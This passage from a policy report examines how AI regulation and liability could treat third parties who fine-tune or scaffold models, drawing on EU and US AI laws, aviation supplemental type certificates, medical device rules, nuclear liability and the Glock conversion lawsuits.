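For a large enough model, even a 1 percent enhancement would have made the modifier a developer in California, if it also cost more than $10 million. The cost condition would have mattered more as computing got cheaper. At the 2024 prices that Mowshowitz cites, 3 × 10²⁵ operations cost $21 million to $33 million. Once prices had fallen to a quarter of the higher estimate, a modifier could have crossed the computing threshold without becoming a developer, because the work would have cost less than $10 million.

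An earlier draft set a relative threshold of 25 percent of the original training compute. It also required developers who allowed fine-tuning to give modifiers the information they needed to tell whether they had crossed it. This is a good answer to the problem that the EU handles with fallback figures. Mowshowitz supported this version, arguing that a developer who did most of the work should bear the consequences. According to a California Senate analysis, an early draft also counted a dangerous capability against the original model even if it would appear only after fine-tuning or other later changes.

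SB 1047's approach has a clear advantage for capability that grows after approval. The bill explicitly made the original developer responsible for cheap enhancements, and that developer was the only party that had to test for them anyway. Like any testing before release, the testing it required would still have missed techniques not yet invented.

### The three state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 focus less on modifiers. According to Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary on unreleased models, SB 53 counts the computing used for retraining toward a model's total, and the Illinois law covers development as well as deployment. The core disclosure duties still begin when a developer deploys a model.

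If retraining counts towards a compute threshold, a developer cannot keep its own model under the threshold by training it in instalments. The effect on people who fine-tune another company's model depends on whether they must also count the original training. If they must, a weekend project on a large open-weight model could put them over the threshold. If they count only their own compute, hardly any of them will ever reach it.

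In practice, a company's size will often matter more than how much computing power it uses. New York's main duties, for example, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A start-up with $50 million in revenue could make a model far better at hacking without having to publish a framework, while a large software company might take on duties after a trivial change if its version counts as a frontier model.

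### "Substantial modification" of high-risk systems

The AI Act has a separate test for "high-risk" AI systems, those in sensitive uses such as hiring, education, policing and critical infrastructure. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) explains that anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to such a system becomes its provider. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the original provider did not foresee or plan in its initial assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

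A new tool or a rewritten prompt could meet this test if its effect was large enough, because the test doesn't depend on computing power. The result also depends on what the provider foresaw, which ties the test to the original assessment. Both features would suit a licence for models.

The test is vague, however, which leaves room for evasion. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes how a company could steer a model with prompts instead of fine-tuning it, then argue that it had not substantially modified the system, even if the effect was the same. The high-risk categories are also limited to uses that can harm individuals, such as by unfairly rejecting a job applicant. A scaffold for breaking into company networks does not obviously belong to any of them. It will also be some time before the test is applied in practice because, as Mayer Brown reports, the Digital Omnibus postponed the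 rules for high-risk uses to 2 December 2027 and those for safety components in regulated products to 2 August 2028.

### Other places to draw the line

A regulator could directly measure how much capability the modifier added. If the original model tested at c, and the regulator approved it with a margin for growth by a factor of g, a modifier would need its own approval once its version tested above c × g. With a tested time horizon of 2 hours and a margin of 3, the threshold is 6 hours. Every version is compared with the original model, so a series of small gains counts in full. Six successive gains of 20 percent would take the horizon to just under 6 hours (2 × 1.2⁶ ≈ 5.97), and whoever made the seventh would need approval.

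Williams and colleagues think capability gain is probably a good proxy for some risks, but they note that someone has to test the modified model and that nobody can know the result until the modification is finished. Testing every modified model would be impractical. It would be better to require a test only when there is reason for concern, and for the regulator to lend out its own test environments, since a small company could not build a simulated network like Zero Energy.

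Another option is to list sensitive domains, such as biological and chemical weapons, and place extra duties on anyone who fine-tunes a model on data about them. This is easy to explain and would spare nearly all small firms. Williams and colleagues doubt that anyone can clearly separate weapons-related data from ordinary biology. A more serious problem may be that a model can gain dangerous abilities without training on data from a listed domain. Kimi K3.1 Pro became much better at hacking even though Moonshot had removed the security material from its further training. A list based on training data would have missed this, so it would be better to list dangerous abilities instead.

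Registration is the lightest option. A modifier above some modest size would tell the regulator which model it had changed, how and why. Williams and colleagues mention 10 percent of the compute threshold that brings an original model under regulation as a possible high starting point for one of their criteria. With the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, that would be 10²⁴, or roughly $1 million at 2024 prices. This starting point would cover most of the budgets that OpenAI imagined for its attacker, but not the 1 percent enhancement. Registration would not prevent anything by itself, but regulators now know very little about who modifies powerful models, and with a register they could tell whether stricter rules were worth having.

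Williams and colleagues sketch a combination of these ideas that would apply only to people who modify an already regulated model. Modifiers would have duties if they knowingly weakened the model's safeguards significantly, or if they had other reason to think they might have made the risk unacceptable. Such reasons could include a warning from the original developer, a marked improvement on tasks in a dangerous field, or heavy use of computing power. They would have to register and then show either that the original safety case still held or that they had dealt with the added risk.

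This is the most promising of the proposals, because it would cover the removal of refusals, which costs almost nothing, and because its definition of a modifier includes people who build scaffolds. It would provide less legal certainty, since modifiers would have to judge their own risk. Williams and colleagues would introduce it only if voluntary guidance and duties on the original developers proved insufficient. It would also work far better on companies than on individuals. A regulator can fine a firm that sells an unregistered hacking agent, but many people who publish open-weight models with the refusals removed do so under pseudonyms, often from other countries.

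## Supplemental type certificates for modified aircraft

US aviation law has a routine procedure for companies that modify someone else's approved product. A company that wants to sell new winglets for a jet it did not build has to test them, show that the changed aircraft is safe, and get its own approval, called a supplemental type certificate. A similar certificate for AI would make people who fine-tune a model, or build a powerful scaffold around it, responsible for testing the result, but it would work only where a regulator could find them.

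### From the original design to an installed modification

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a design by issuing a type certificate. The certificate covers the drawings and specifications, the operating limits (such as a maximum speed) and the safety rules that the design has met. Each aircraft built to the design also needs its own airworthiness certificate.

eCFR's *Subpart D—Changes to Type Certificates*, from the online edition of US federal regulations, sorts later changes by their effect. A minor change has "no appreciable effect" on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability or anything else that matters for airworthiness. All other changes are major. If a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to check nearly the whole aircraft again, the applicant needs a new type certificate. The cost and effort of making the change don't matter, whereas the European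 Union's line for AI modifiers depends mainly on how much computing they used.

An aircraft's manufacturer can have a major change added to its own type certificate. Anyone else must apply for a supplemental type certificate under eCFR's *Subpart E—Supplemental Type Certificates*. The applicant must supply technical data, show that the change and every area it affects meet the safety rules, certify in writing that they do, and let the FAA inspect and test the aircraft. The certificate approves both the modification and its effect on the original design, according to an FAA definition in Flying's *What to Know About Supplemental Type Certificates*.

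Safety rules often become stricter after an aircraft type is approved. Section 21.101 of the regulations therefore requires a change, and the areas it affects, to meet the rules in force on the day of the application. An applicant may use older rules if the FAA finds that the change isn't significant, or that meeting the newer rules would be impractical or add little to safety. Unaffected parts can also stay under the older rules, and so can most changes to aircraft of 6,000 pounds or less. A change always counts as significant if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. The FAA also has to consider earlier design changes, which makes it harder to avoid the newer rules by splitting a large change into small ones.

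These categories are still hard to apply, although the procedure dates to at least 1964. The FAA published guidance, *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016), and later asked an advisory committee to define 14 terms, including "substantial change" and "impractical". The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *Addendum to Final Report* (2026) proposes new wording for most of them.

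After the FAA approves a modification, the certificate holder must give each installer written permission to install it. An authorised inspector or repair station then checks the work and records it on a form. The owner gets one copy and the FAA gets another, so the agency can find out which aircraft have a particular modification.

The certificate holder must also report certain dangerous failures to the FAA within 24 hours of establishing that they happened. These include flight control faults that interfere with normal control of the aircraft. The original manufacturer has the same duty for its own products. If the FAA issues an airworthiness directive, a binding order to correct an unsafe condition, the manufacturer may have to design a fix and make the instructions available to every operator. The manufacturer does not have to test what other companies add to its aircraft.

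### Tamarack's active winglets

Winglets are upturned wingtips that reduce drag but put more load on the wing. Manufacturers usually reinforce the wing to carry them (National Business Aviation Association, 2019). Tamarack Aerospace Group instead fits winglets to Cessna's Citation light jets using a system called ATLAS, which extends each wing and adds a small control surface to the extension. When the system detects a sudden load, both surfaces automatically move together to relieve it.

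The British company Cranfield Aerospace Solutions supported the certification and held the supplemental certificate. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approved the design in December 2015, and the FAA accepted that approval a year later. One danger was that only one of the surfaces would move and make the aircraft roll. *Aviation Accident Final Report* (2021), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how certification pilots tested this at 240 knots. The jet rolled at more than 20 degrees per second, but the pilot reacted within three seconds and recovered.

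In February 2018 a pilot reported that a jet with ATLAS had rolled to about 30 degrees by itself. In April, Cranfield and Tamarack issued a service bulletin, a manufacturer's instruction to owners, about a screw that could come loose inside the control units. Another uncommanded roll followed in August.

On 30 November 2018, a Citation with ATLAS took off from Jeffersonville, Indiana, for Chicago. It was climbing through cloud on autopilot when it began to roll left. About three seconds later the autopilot disconnected. The bank reached nearly 90 degrees, and the pilot radioed that he was "unable to gain control". The jet hit the ground near Memphis, Indiana, about 35 seconds after the roll began, killing the pilot and both passengers. The owner had installed ATLAS six months earlier, and the control units had already been reworked to secure the screw.

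Pilots reported three more rolls in early 2019. In the most serious, on 13 April, a jet leaving Bournemouth banked to 75 degrees before the pilot recovered. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2020) found that an electrical failure had moved one surface without the other. The pilot didn't know about the emergency procedures that came with the modification, and the certification flights had not shown how severe such a failure could be.

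EASA responded on 19 April with an emergency order to switch off ATLAS and fix its surfaces in place. Cranfield's instructions called for strong adhesive tape to hold them. The FAA considered the tape too poorly tested and prohibited all flight by the modified jets from 24 May. Its order, *Airworthiness Directives; Textron Aviation, Inc. Airplanes* (2019), required a cockpit placard reading "ALL FLIGHT IS PROHIBITED" and estimated that 76 US aircraft were affected. Worldwide, the two agencies effectively grounded 91 jets, according to the trade publication FlightGlobal. The pilots' association AOPA reports that Tamarack filed for bankruptcy protection.

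The solution combined the screw repair with strips on the edges of the control surfaces, which make the airflow push a surface back into line if it loses power. Tamarack said all but two of the modified jets already had both. On 10 July, 47 days after grounding the jets, the FAA let those with these changes fly again. EASA lifted its restrictions in August. The FAA later replaced the flight ban with a permanent rule requiring the changes, and the supplemental certificate now includes them.

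The FAA explained its reasoning in *Airworthiness Directives; Textron Aviation, Inc. Airplanes* (2020), its proposal for that rule. ATLAS had met the certification requirements, but an incident then exposed a kind of failure that nobody had anticipated. Fourteen people told the FAA that they had flown with the winglets for a long time without trouble, and it replied that good experience did not rule out an unsafe condition. The FAA also agreed that the operator of the jet in the European incident had not followed the service bulletin, but said that bulletins are optional until an aviation authority makes them compulsory. The repair for the loose screw had existed for a year before the Bournemouth flight.

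### The dispute over the crash

In November 2021 the NTSB concluded that the left ATLAS surface had probably caused the Indiana crash by deploying, for unknown reasons, without the right one. Marks on the wreckage suggested that the left surface was fully raised on impact, and six electrical pins in its control unit were bent. Tamarack denied that its winglets had contributed, and in January 2022 it asked the NTSB to reconsider.

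AIN's *NTSB Revises Probable Cause for Citation Accident* (2024) calls the outcome a rare success for such a petition. On re-examination, the NTSB found other marks that matched a neutral position, and it accepted that the impact could have bent the pins. It also removed the Bournemouth incident from the analysis to avoid implying that the same fault had caused the crash. In February 2024, it changed the probable cause to the pilot's inability to regain control after a left roll that began for undetermined reasons.

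The NTSB did not accept all of Tamarack's arguments. Tamarack had pointed out that the autopilot disconnects if the aircraft rolls faster than 10 degrees per second or banks beyond 45 degrees, but the original report gave a roll rate of about 5 degrees per second and a bank of about 30 degrees. A failure of ATLAS could have disconnected the autopilot only by exceeding one of those limits. The NTSB replied that it had estimated the roll rate from imprecise position data, and that the true rate could have exceeded the limit. Its original figures allow for this, because an aircraft that goes from level to a 30-degree bank in three seconds rolls at an average of 10 degrees per second.

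The revision leaves the cause undetermined and does not rule out the winglets. Investigators found no reports of uncommanded rolls in jets of this family without ATLAS, which is good evidence that the system had a fault but does not prove that the fault caused this crash. The jet had no flight data recorder, and ATLAS did not record faults or how its surfaces moved; the rules did not require either.

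Tamarack's business recovered, and by 2024 nearly 200 CitationJets had its winglets. In March 2023 another jet with ATLAS lost its left winglet over the Gulf of Mexico and landed safely. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* on that flight does not identify the cause either, because nobody recovered the control surface.

### Several approved changes on one aircraft

Modifications that are safe separately may be dangerous together. On 15 February 2010, a Cessna T337G lost part of its right wing during a low pass over a New Jersey runway, and all five people aboard died. The aircraft had been modified under 22 supplemental type certificates, including those for winglets, wingtip fuel tanks and a kit for short runways.

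The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* attributes this crash to the pilots, who pulled up at about 160 knots although a placard gave a limit of 135. But it also found that nobody had evaluated the combined effect of the modifications on the wing. Each modification was acceptable by itself, and the FAA offered installers no guidance on how several might interact. The FAA later published guidance in *Compatibility of Changes to Type Design Installed on Aircraft* (2016). Certificates for use on more than one aircraft must now include an instruction for the installer to check that the new change is compatible with earlier ones.

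The number of combinations would be much larger for AI. If a regulator separately certified ten fine-tuned versions of a model, ten scaffolds and ten sets of tools, it would issue 30 certificates, but customers could assemble 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 systems. Each certificate would have to list the combinations it covered, or someone would have to test each new combination before it was used.

### Servicing and remanufacturing medical devices

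US medical device rules distinguish between servicing a device and remanufacturing it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published guidance on this in May 2024. According to a summary in the trade magazine 24x7, servicing is routine maintenance, while remanufacturing significantly changes a device's performance, safety or intended use.

A remanufacturer takes on many of a manufacturer's duties. Hogan Lovells' *FDA finalizes guidance on “Remanufacturing” vs “Servicing”* lists registration, authorisation before sale, incident reports, quality controls and labelling. The FDA generally does not enforce such requirements against independent companies that only service devices, according to Morgan Lewis' *FDA Clarifies Distinction Between Device Remanufacturing and Servicing in Final Guidance* (2024).

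The distinction between servicing and remanufacturing would be useful for AI, because many downstream changes correct faults or adapt a model's tone without making it more dangerous. A hospital's repairer can compare a device with its original specifications, but an AI model has no specification for the most it can do, so the regulator would have to use the capability measured at approval. A company that taught a model the names of its products would then be servicing the model, while one that doubled the model's time horizon on hacking tasks would be remanufacturing it.

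### A certificate for AI modifiers

A regulator could adapt most of the aviation procedure. Its record of an approved model would identify the exact weights, the test results and the conditions of use. Anyone whose change appreciably affected a dangerous ability or a safeguard would have to test the modified version and apply for a certificate.

The original developer cannot test a scaffold that does not exist yet, but the company that builds it can. That company also knows which tools and how many tokens its product uses. If the regulator copied section 21.101, the company would face the tests in force when it applied, even if the underlying model had passed older ones. A powerful new scaffold would count as a significant change, because it undermines the assumption that the original test drew out nearly everything the model could do.

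Testers would need to separate the modifier's contribution from growth that had happened anyway. Suppose a model had a time horizon of 2 hours when it was approved, and the capability threshold is 6 hours. A year later, a company's modified version tests at 7 hours, but the original model now reaches 5 hours when tested with the same larger token budget. The modifier has added only 2 of the 5 extra hours. The regulator should still refuse the certificate because the modified version is over the threshold, but it also has reason to review the original approval.

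Deciding which abilities to test would be harder. An aircraft engineer can work out which parts of a wing will carry more load because of a winglet, but nobody can yet reliably predict which abilities fine-tuning will change. General further training made Kimi K3 better at hacking, for example. Applicants with large fine-tunes would therefore need to test for every dangerous ability that the licence covers, not just those related to their training data.

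Modifiers would also need help from the original developer. A winglet company can buy a jet and measure it, but a customer of a hosted model may have no access to the weights or to a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. Giving every applicant such a version would create a new risk, so it would be safer for the developer to supply it only to the regulator, or to a laboratory the regulator trusts, to test the customer's scaffold.

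The duties that Williams and colleagues propose for some modifiers are much like those of a supplemental certificate. Their proposal relies more on what modifiers know or suspect about the danger, whereas an aviation-style scheme would rely on how the regulator defines a major change.

That definition would largely determine whether the scheme was affordable. If each of the 18,000 organisations building on OpenAI's models through Microsoft at the end of 2023 submitted one change a year, and each review took one reviewer two weeks, the regulator would need 800 reviewers working 45 weeks a year. If it reviewed only major changes, and these were 1 percent of the total, it would need eight. Aviation's test of "no appreciable effect" would probably be too strict, because most useful scaffolds have some effect on what a model can do. The regulator could instead require a certificate only when a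 change used up the safety margin in the original approval.

Reviews would also have to be much faster than in aviation, where the FAA took a year just to accept EASA's approval of ATLAS. Scaffolds can change every few days, so a certified company would need permission to approve its own minor updates by an agreed method, as the FAA already allows for minor changes to aircraft.

### Where a regulator could enforce it

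Commercial agent products are the best candidates. Their makers are identifiable, have customers and want to stay in business, and a regulator could buy the product to check that it matched the certified version. Large customers could refuse uncertified products. The maker can usually send a correction to every user, but users may ignore an optional one, as the operator of the jet in the European incident did. The regulator would therefore need the power to make corrections compulsory.

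Certified agents should also keep detailed logs of their actions. After the Indiana crash, more than five years of investigation and dispute did not establish what ATLAS had done, because nothing had recorded it. Logs from an AI agent would cost little by comparison, but they could contain customers' private data and would need protection.

Large fine-tunes are also fairly easy to supervise, because they require many chips and only a few organisations can afford them. A company planning to spend millions of dollars on further training could reasonably wait a few weeks for a review. If it then published the weights, however, the certificate would cover only the version it had submitted, not what anonymous users later made from it.

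The provider of a hosted model could do some of the work of an aircraft mechanic. It could check a customer's certificate before allowing fine-tuning or a very large token budget, and cut off access if the regulator withdrew the certificate. Scaffolds would be harder to check because they often run on the customer's computers. The provider sees only the requests that reach its model, so a customer could certify one scaffold and use another.

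The scheme would fail for most private scaffolds. A working scaffold can be very short, and coding agents can write new ones within hours. An aircraft owner who adds winglets needs parts, a hangar and a mechanic, and anyone can see the result. A criminal can build a scaffold alone, run it on a downloaded model and delete it the same day.

Larger token budgets don't fit the scheme either, because a user who uses more tokens has not modified anything. The closest counterpart in aviation is an operating limit, like the maximum speed on a cockpit placard. A licence could set a similar limit on tokens, but only for a hosted model.

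## Who pays when a third party's enhancement causes harm

A certificate scheme would miss many of the people who modify models, so some models will cause harm after enhancements that nobody approved. The victims may never find the criminal who used the model, and whoever fine-tuned it or built the scaffold may have little money. The original developer is usually richer and easier to find, but it may have had nothing to do with the enhancement.

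Laws on other dangerous products differ on who must pay when a modified product causes harm. Nuclear treaties make the operator of a plant pay and protect the companies that designed or modified it. A European directive on products sold from 9 December 2026 can make the modifier pay. In four US states, courts have let governments sue a gunmaker over conversions that criminals carried out.

### How nuclear law directs claims to the operator

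Channelling of liability is a legal rule that directs all claims for a kind of accident to one party. The Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963 apply this rule to nuclear accidents. According to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Exposé des Motifs of the Paris Convention* (2020), the official explanation of that treaty, the operator of a nuclear installation is liable for an accident there even if it was not at fault, and with a few exceptions nobody else is liable. National authorities decide who counts as the operator and normally choose the licence holder.

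Victims cannot sue the companies that supplied the plant with services, materials or equipment, including any that helped to modify it. An operator that has paid the victims cannot recover the money from its suppliers either, unless a contract expressly allows it. The operator can recover the money from an individual who caused the damage on purpose, but not from that person's employer.

The agency gives two main reasons for this. Without channelling, every supplier would have to insure itself against the same accident, and insurers can cover only a limited amount of nuclear risk in total. Channelling lets them use all of that capacity to cover the operator. It also spares victims long lawsuits over which of many companies was at fault.

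The United States belongs to neither treaty. *Channelling of Nuclear Third Party Liability towards the Operator*, a law journal article, notes that an operator can be exclusively liable either legally or economically, and the US system is the economic kind. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, victims may in principle sue a reactor's designer, but the operator's insurance covers whoever turns out to be liable. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describes where the money comes from:

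1. The operator buys $500 million of private insurance for each site. In 2025 this cost about $1.1 million a year for a site with one reactor.
2. If the damage exceeds $500 million, the licensees of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. That makes 95 × $158 million ≈ $15 billion.
3. If that isn't enough, each pays up to 5 percent more, or about $7.9 million per reactor, which adds $750 million.
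4. Congress then decides whether to provide further relief.

The total before Congress steps in is about $16.3 billion. Reactor owners pay most of this only after an accident, through the second layer's "retrospective premiums" (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 tested the scheme on a small scale. Insurers had money ready for families by the time Pennsylvania's governor recommended that some of them leave, and later compensated more than 600 people and families for lost wages. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million. Channelling got money to people quickly, but it did not prevent lawsuits, the last of which ended in 2003.

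### Reactor designers and AI developers

An AI law that directed every claim to the original developer would reverse the nuclear rule. A company that trains a model most resembles a company that designs a reactor, and nuclear law shields the designer from claims. The operator pays because it runs the plant and decides who may work on it. The provider of a hosted model also runs the model and decides who may fine-tune it, so directing claims to that provider would follow the nuclear rule fairly closely. With an open-weight model, whoever runs the copy is closest to an operator.

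*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues instead that AI companies should remain responsible for downstream harm even when other people misuse their models, just as nuclear operators answer for harm that third parties cause if security at the plant was inadequate. The Paris Convention is stricter than this, because the operator that last held stolen nuclear material generally remains liable however good its security was. Under the same rule, an AI developer would pay for harm from a stolen copy of its model's weights, however the thief had enhanced it.

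A developer that publishes its weights hands the model over on purpose, unlike one whose weights are stolen. Nuclear law has a rule for deliberate handovers. *Nuclear Liability in Transport* (2026), a guide from the nuclear transport industry body WNTI, explains that the sender of a shipment stops being liable once another operator accepts liability in a written contract or, if no contract settles the matter, takes charge of the material. The recipient is normally a licensed operator with its own insurance. Nobody may hand out reactor fuel to the public, so nuclear law offers no precedent for an open release, either for or against the developer.

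### Modified products in American law

Ordinary US product liability starts from a product's condition when the maker sold it. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential 1965 summary of American law, makes a seller liable for a dangerous defect if the product reaches the user "without substantial change in the condition in which it is sold". A later substantial modification can therefore defeat a claim against the maker. Many states still allow the claim if the maker could have foreseen the modification, because a careful designer plans for what customers are likely to do.

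States differ on how much protection this gives a maker. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastics moulding machine, and the machine crushed a worker's hand. Although the manufacturer knew that this customer altered its machines, New York's highest court ruled that the manufacturer was not liable, because it had sold a safe machine and had no duty to build a gate that nobody could defeat. A developer could make a similar argument about an open-weight model after someone has removed its refusals. The defence would be weaker in a state where liability depends on what the maker could foresee, since people have published thousands of models with their safeguards disabled.

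Foreseeability roughly follows the division between the elicitation gap and later growth. At release, a developer can foresee that people will use published scaffolds, spend more tokens and fine-tune the model on well-known kinds of data. In 2020 OpenAI could not have foreseen chain-of-thought prompting in any detail. But a victim's lawyer might argue that a developer need not foresee the exact technique, because everyone in the industry has known for years that new techniques keep appearing. Developers would be liable for nearly all growth after approval if a court accepted this argument, but would escape liability for most of it if the court required that they could have foreseen the specific technique.

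A victim could also sue for negligence, which depends on how carefully the developer behaved. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about a tugboat with no working radio. Few tugs carried one at the time, but the court still found that the owner had breached its duty, since a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. A developer that skipped a worst-case fine-tuning test could similarly lose even if its competitors skipped it too. The victim would still have to show that the test would have made a difference. American courts have also disagreed about whether software is a product, and a defendant can argue that the criminal's act, not the model, caused the harm.

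### Pistols that criminals convert to automatic fire

Lawsuits against the gunmaker Glock test how far a maker is liable for other people's modifications. A small device called a switch turns many Glock pistols into machine guns, which are illegal for nearly all civilians. The Superior Court of New Jersey's *Order Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) summarises the state's allegations that a switch costs under $20, takes minutes to install and lets the pistol fire at up to 1,200 rounds a minute. The state also alleges that Glock has known about the problem for years and showed in Europe that it could change the design.

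Glock replied that its pistols are safe as sold and that criminals create the danger afterwards. New Jersey answered that a manufacturer must design for foreseeable alterations, even criminal ones. In October 2025 the judge let the case continue.

Glock has a defence that AI developers lack. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, a federal law from 2005, bars most suits against gunmakers over criminal misuse. One exception covers design defects, but if the shooting was a deliberate crime, the law treats the crime as the sole cause. Another applies when a gunmaker knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns and the violation helped cause the harm. In June 2025 the US Supreme Court threw out a suit by Mexico against Smith & Wesson, but confirmed that this second exception can make a gunmaker liable for what a third party did with its weapon. The New Jersey judge relied on that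 part of the ruling.

Minnesota's case survived for similar reasons. The Hennepin County District Court's *Order Denying Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2025) explains that if one claim fits an exception, the whole suit can proceed, including its negligence and product liability claims. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison defeats motion to dismiss in lawsuit against Glock* (2025), the judge found that the state had sufficiently alleged that illegal conversion was "foreseeable and known" to Glock. Judges also refused to dismiss suits by Chicago, according to Bloomberg Government's *Glock Inc. Must Face Chicago Lawsuit Over Pistol 'Switches'* (2025), and by Baltimore and Maryland, as Pryce reported in the Baltimore Sun. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so none of these rulings establishes that Glock is liable.

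California has dealt with the problem through a statute, AB 1127. Since 1 July 2026, it has prohibited dealers from selling most pistols that a person can convert by hand or with household tools (California Department of Justice, *New and Amended Firearms/Weapons Laws*, 2026). A dealer can be fined up to $1,000 for a first violation and loses its licence after a third. The law also requires gun companies to take reasonable steps to prevent people from installing switches.

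The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1127* (2025), an analysis of the bill, explains how victims can enforce that duty. A victim must show that the company created a foreseeable risk of the harm and could have taken reasonable steps to prevent or greatly reduce it. The company must then prove that it took such steps. A small plastic notch that makes conversion slightly harder doesn't exempt a pistol from the sales ban. But a company that redesigns its pistols so that switches no longer work may sell them again, according to Everytown's *AB 1127 Stops the Spread of DIY Machine Guns in California*, a fact sheet from the bill's sponsor.

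California's ban may not survive. The federal government sued on the day it took effect (*DOJ Challenges California's Ban on Sales of Glock-Style Handguns* (2026)), though a judge refused to suspend it (Edwards (2026), *California Glock Ban Won't Be Halted After Judge Denies DOJ Motion*). *Judge pauses CT ban on sale of 'convertible pistols'*, by Dwyer (2026), reported in October that a federal judge had temporarily blocked a similar ban in Connecticut. These disputes are largely about the constitutional right to bear arms, which has no bearing on AI.

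California's rule suits pistols because there is one well-known conversion and a design that prevents it. Removing refusals from an open-weight model is just as foreseeable, but nobody knows how to build a model that resists it. A developer could filter dangerous material out of the training data, which has had mixed results, or offer the model only as a hosted service. A law that required developers to prevent conversion, rather than just take reasonable steps against it, would therefore effectively ban powerful open-weight models.

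### The European Union's new directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It expressly covers software, and victims do not have to prove that the maker was careless. It applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026, because a correction published in May 2026 changed "after 9 December 2026" to "after 8 December". The old rules continue to apply to products already on the market before then.

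Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market or into commercial use, counts as its manufacturer. If EU or national safety rules define a substantial modification for that kind of product, their definition applies. Otherwise, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions:

- it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment;
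- it creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

Like the AI Act's similar test for high-risk systems, this test could cover a new scaffold. But an enhancement isn't substantial if the developer's risk assessment covered it, and the modifier then does not become a manufacturer. Oddly, a developer that anticipates more enhancements therefore keeps more of the liability. The directive partly corrects this by requiring courts that are deciding whether a product was defective to consider any reasonably foreseeable use and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it, so a developer can't escape liability simply by leaving common scaffolds out of its assessment.

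A modification stays within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorises or consents to it, so a provider that sells fine-tuning through its own service would probably remain liable for the result. Courts will have to decide whether an open-weight licence that permits modification amounts to consent.

Manufacturers can defend themselves by proving that the defect probably did not exist when they released the product. They can also prove that nobody could have discovered it with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this second defence. If the manufacturer keeps control of the product after release, the relevant knowledge includes whatever researchers learn while it has that control. The provider of a hosted model would have to keep up with new enhancements for as long as it offers the model. The publisher of an open-weight model could argue that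 its control ended on the day of release.

If the developer and the modifier are both liable, the victim can claim the full amount from either one, and the one that pays can seek a contribution from the other. A criminal's part in the harm does not reduce what the developer owes the victim, and no contract with a customer can limit the victim's rights.

These rules are strict, but they would not cover many of the losses an enhanced model might cause. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the loss of data that they don't use for work. A patient hurt when hackers shut down a hospital could sue, but the hospital could not use the directive to recover the cost of rebuilding its network. The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. A hobbyist who publishes a fine-tuned model is probably exempt,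 but a company that gives away weights to attract customers probably is not.

### Should the original developer pay?

The argument for directing claims to the original developer rests on four premises:

1. The developer knows more about the model than anyone else.
2. It chooses whether to publish the weights and which enhancements to offer its customers.
3. It can buy insurance against the harm, while most victims and many modifiers cannot.
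4. If it expects to pay for harm from later enhancements, it will allow for them in its tests, its prices and its choice of how to release the model.

The developer knows the most on the day of release, but a company that later builds a hacking agent knows more about that agent, including its tools, token budget and customers. A rule that charges only the developer gives this company no reason to use what it knows. Suppose the company could spend $1 million a year on monitoring that would prevent $5 million of expected harm. If the developer pays for all the harm, the company saves nothing by monitoring. The developer would be willing to pay for the monitoring but may not know that the agent exists.

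Nobody can control what people do with open weights after release, and critics of developer liability also raise this as an objection. But the developer could have kept the weights private, and it knew that it could never recall them. This is a good answer to the objection when the harm was foreseeable at the time of release, though it is less convincing when the harm comes from a technique that someone invents five years later.

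Liability could also prevent open releases that would do more good than harm. Suppose that publishing a model would earn its developer $20 million, bring other people $500 million in benefits and cause $50 million in expected harm. Society would gain $470 million, but a developer that had to pay for the harm would lose $30 million and so keep the model private. A hosted model's provider has less of this problem, because it can charge users for part of the benefit. This objection is strong only if open release brings large benefits, and the expected harm from a model that can take over company networks might be far greater than $50 million.

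Insurance is harder to arrange for AI than for reactors. A reactor's licensed power keeps the insured hazard roughly constant. An AI insurer would cover a hazard that can grow during the policy, and nobody can reliably forecast that growth. The insurer could sell one-year policies and re-test the model before each renewal. That would work for a hosted model, which the provider could withdraw if it lost its cover. Once a developer has published the weights, the hazard remains even if no insurer will renew.

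The worst losses could also exceed everything the developer owns. A developer worth $2 billion might have a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion catastrophe. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but because the developer can lose no more than $2 billion, its expected loss is only $2 million a year. It has little financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed extra damages in smaller cases that could easily have been catastrophes, so that developers pay for the risk while they can still afford to.

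The fourth premise may be the most useful for licensing. A regulator that sets a safety margin has to predict capability growth itself, while liability gives the developer a financial reason to predict it well. But a developer will consider only the harm it expects a court to hold it liable for, and only up to the value of its assets. The argument makes a good case for holding developers liable for harm from enhancements to hosted models and from foreseeable enhancements to open ones, but it doesn't justify exempting the people who make the enhancements.

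### American proposals

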